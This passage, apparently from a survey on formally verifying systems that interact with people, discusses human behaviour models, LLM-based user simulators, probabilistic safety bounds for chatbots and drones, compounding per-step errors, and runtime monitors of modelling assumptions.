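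Badings and colleagues assume that the drone can choose a new strategy each day after seeing the weather, and that the model for each sampled day is exact. In *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) drop both assumptions. They look for one policy for all environments and learn an interval MDP for each sampled environment from trial runs. Their guarantee accounts for the errors from sampling few environments and from having few runs in each. The user can also discard the worst few environments, which raises the guaranteed performance but increases the risk that a new environment falls short of it. If each sampled environment were a person, this would mean discarding the people for whom the system works worst.

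### A single fitted model

Many studies use a single probabilistic model of a person. *Correct-by-Construction Advanced Driver Assistance Systems based on a Cognitive Architecture* (2019) converts a psychological model of a driver's perception and control into a Markov chain that PRISM can check. The survey *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes Markov chains learned from the logs of an app with thousands of users.

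Other models are fitted to much less data. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) pools data from 16 online participants to fit one model of how trust in a robot affects people's actions. Pooling treats the participants as interchangeable, but evidence from physical work with robots contradicts this assumption. In a pilot study for *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people reach for a target while a robot either helped or disturbed them, with probabilities from 10% to 90%. Responses to the uncertainty differed greatly from person to person, and the probabilities people perceived could differ from the true ones.

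Developers of AI agents often use a language model to simulate the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 such simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an agent helps a user. The simulators were more uniform and more cooperative than people. They volunteered more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong. A model fitted to the simulators would therefore leave out some of the behaviour most likely to cause trouble.

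Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the user. Compared with human users in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, simulated users made the agent look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. They were worst at standing in for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

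Formal bounds on a chatbot's harmful output can avoid the need to bound human behaviour by fixing what the user writes. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) gives bounds for one prompt at a time, so the guarantee does not cover a user who rephrases the request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) suggests extending its estimates to whole conversations by sampling replies from a simulated user, but the result would depend on how realistic the simulator is.

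### People who adapt or act together

Even perfect data about past behaviour may not cover what people do once the system is in use. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who become more aggressive around automated vehicles as they get used to them. In the junction example from the section on games, a driver facing a vehicle that always waits does best by always going. Data from before the vehicle arrived can't show this response, and collecting more of it only narrows the interval around the old behaviour.

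People may also act at the same time. Suppose an electricity network can cope if up to five of its 100 large customers switch on their machines in the same minute, and each does so with probability 1%:

| How the customers' choices are related | Probability that more than five switch on |
|---|---|
| independent | 0.05% |
| all respond to the same price signal | 1% |
| worst case | 16.7% |

In the worst case, exactly six customers switch on together one-sixth of the time, and at other times nobody does. If the six are chosen at random each time, each customer still switches on 1% of the time. Data on individual customers would look the same in all three cases, so the model also needs an assumption about how their choices are related.

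### Small errors over many steps

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for a world model that may be wrong. If the model fails with probability at most ε at each step, and the system is certain to meet its specification as long as the model holds, then it meets the specification for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the formula gives only about 0.37. Keeping the result at 0.99 would require an ε of about 0.00001. The real probability of success may be much higher, because the formula counts every failure of the model as harmful.

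But the formula can also be too optimistic if ε is only an average. Suppose the model fails at each step in one run out of 1,000:

| Which runs fail | Probability of no failure in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| the same runs at every step | 0.999 |
| independent at each step | 0.37 |
| a different run at each step | 0 |

To rule out the last row, the bound on ε has to hold at every step given everything that has happened so far. This is hard to justify when people learn from earlier steps.

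Bounds on chatbots shrink in the same way. If a chatbot stays safe with probability at least 0.99 at every turn, the bound for 50 turns is 0.605. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) improves on this by dividing conversations into types, with separate bounds for staying in one type and for moving to another. For example, if at most five of the 50 turns can be of a risky type with a bound of 0.99, and the other turns have a bound of 0.999, the bound for the whole conversation rises to 0.91. This requires a justified limit on how often the user can steer the conversation into the risky type.

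### When no controller passes

The main objection to worst-case models of people is that they may rule out every useful system. If the model allows drivers to do anything, even a parked car fails a safety check, because somebody can drive into it.

Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues encountered this problem with a surveillance drone in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (2015). The drone flies between six waypoints while an operator steers its camera and, at three of the waypoints, may choose the next road. If the operator can choose freely, they can send the drone round the same three waypoints forever, so it never visits the other three. On a shorter mission, the worst-case expected time was about 3,500 units when the operator chose the road wherever they were allowed to. With fixed probabilities for the operator's choices, the mission took about 400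 units, or about 1,040 if the drone avoided all dangerous areas.

Feng and colleagues therefore limit the operator's freedom. With a given probability, the operator leaves the choice of road to the drone, and otherwise the operator may choose any road. This resembles a contamination model, except that the drone makes the best choice when it decides. When the operator left at least 40% of the choices to the drone, the worst-case time fell to a few hundred units.

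They also propose replacing complete freedom with a smaller credal set for each decision. The analysis finds the corner of the set that most delays the mission, and researchers then study whether operators ever behave that way. If they don't, the modeller can cut off that corner and repeat the analysis. This directs data collection to where it most improves the bound. The figures for operators' accuracy and fatigue in this study were invented to follow trends in research on human performance. For a related paper, *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, Elfar, Zhu and colleagues ran experiments with people to learn how operators check a drone's reported position when an attacker may have falsified it.

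A tighter model needs monitoring, because people may stop behaving as it assumes. Dalrymple and colleagues want monitors to check the assumptions during operation and hand control to a backup system if an assumption fails. The backup can't just switch off a moving car, for example, so it needs its own, more basic safety specification and weaker assumptions. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again before renewal, so each guarantee has to cover fewer steps.

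A monitor can detect a broken assumption much faster if the assumption is that people never do something than if it limits how often they do it. Suppose a merging vehicle's model assumes that at most 6% of drivers speed up, and the true share rises to 30%. A monitor that raises an alarm when at least five drivers in 20 speed up would detect the change within the next 20 merges about 76% of the time, with a false alarm rate of about 0.6%. But those 20 merges would cause three collisions on average. If the model instead assumes that nobody speeds up, a single driver speeding up shows that the assumption is false, and the vehicle may still have time to abandon the merge.

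The remaining reply is to make the guarantee conditional on the assumption about people. *Counter-example Guided Learning of Bounds on Environment Behavior* (2020) learns a cautious bound on other people's behaviour from data, then verifies the system under that bound. If verification fails, it uses the counterexamples to refine the bound. One of its examples is a lane change beside a human driver, with a bound learned from real driving data. The guarantee holds only while people stay within the bound. In the merging example, the probability of a collision is at most 1% if the driver doesn't speed up, and the records give 99% confidence that at most 1.3% of drivers do. Adding the two gives an overall bound of 2.3%, provided that future drivers behave like those in the records.
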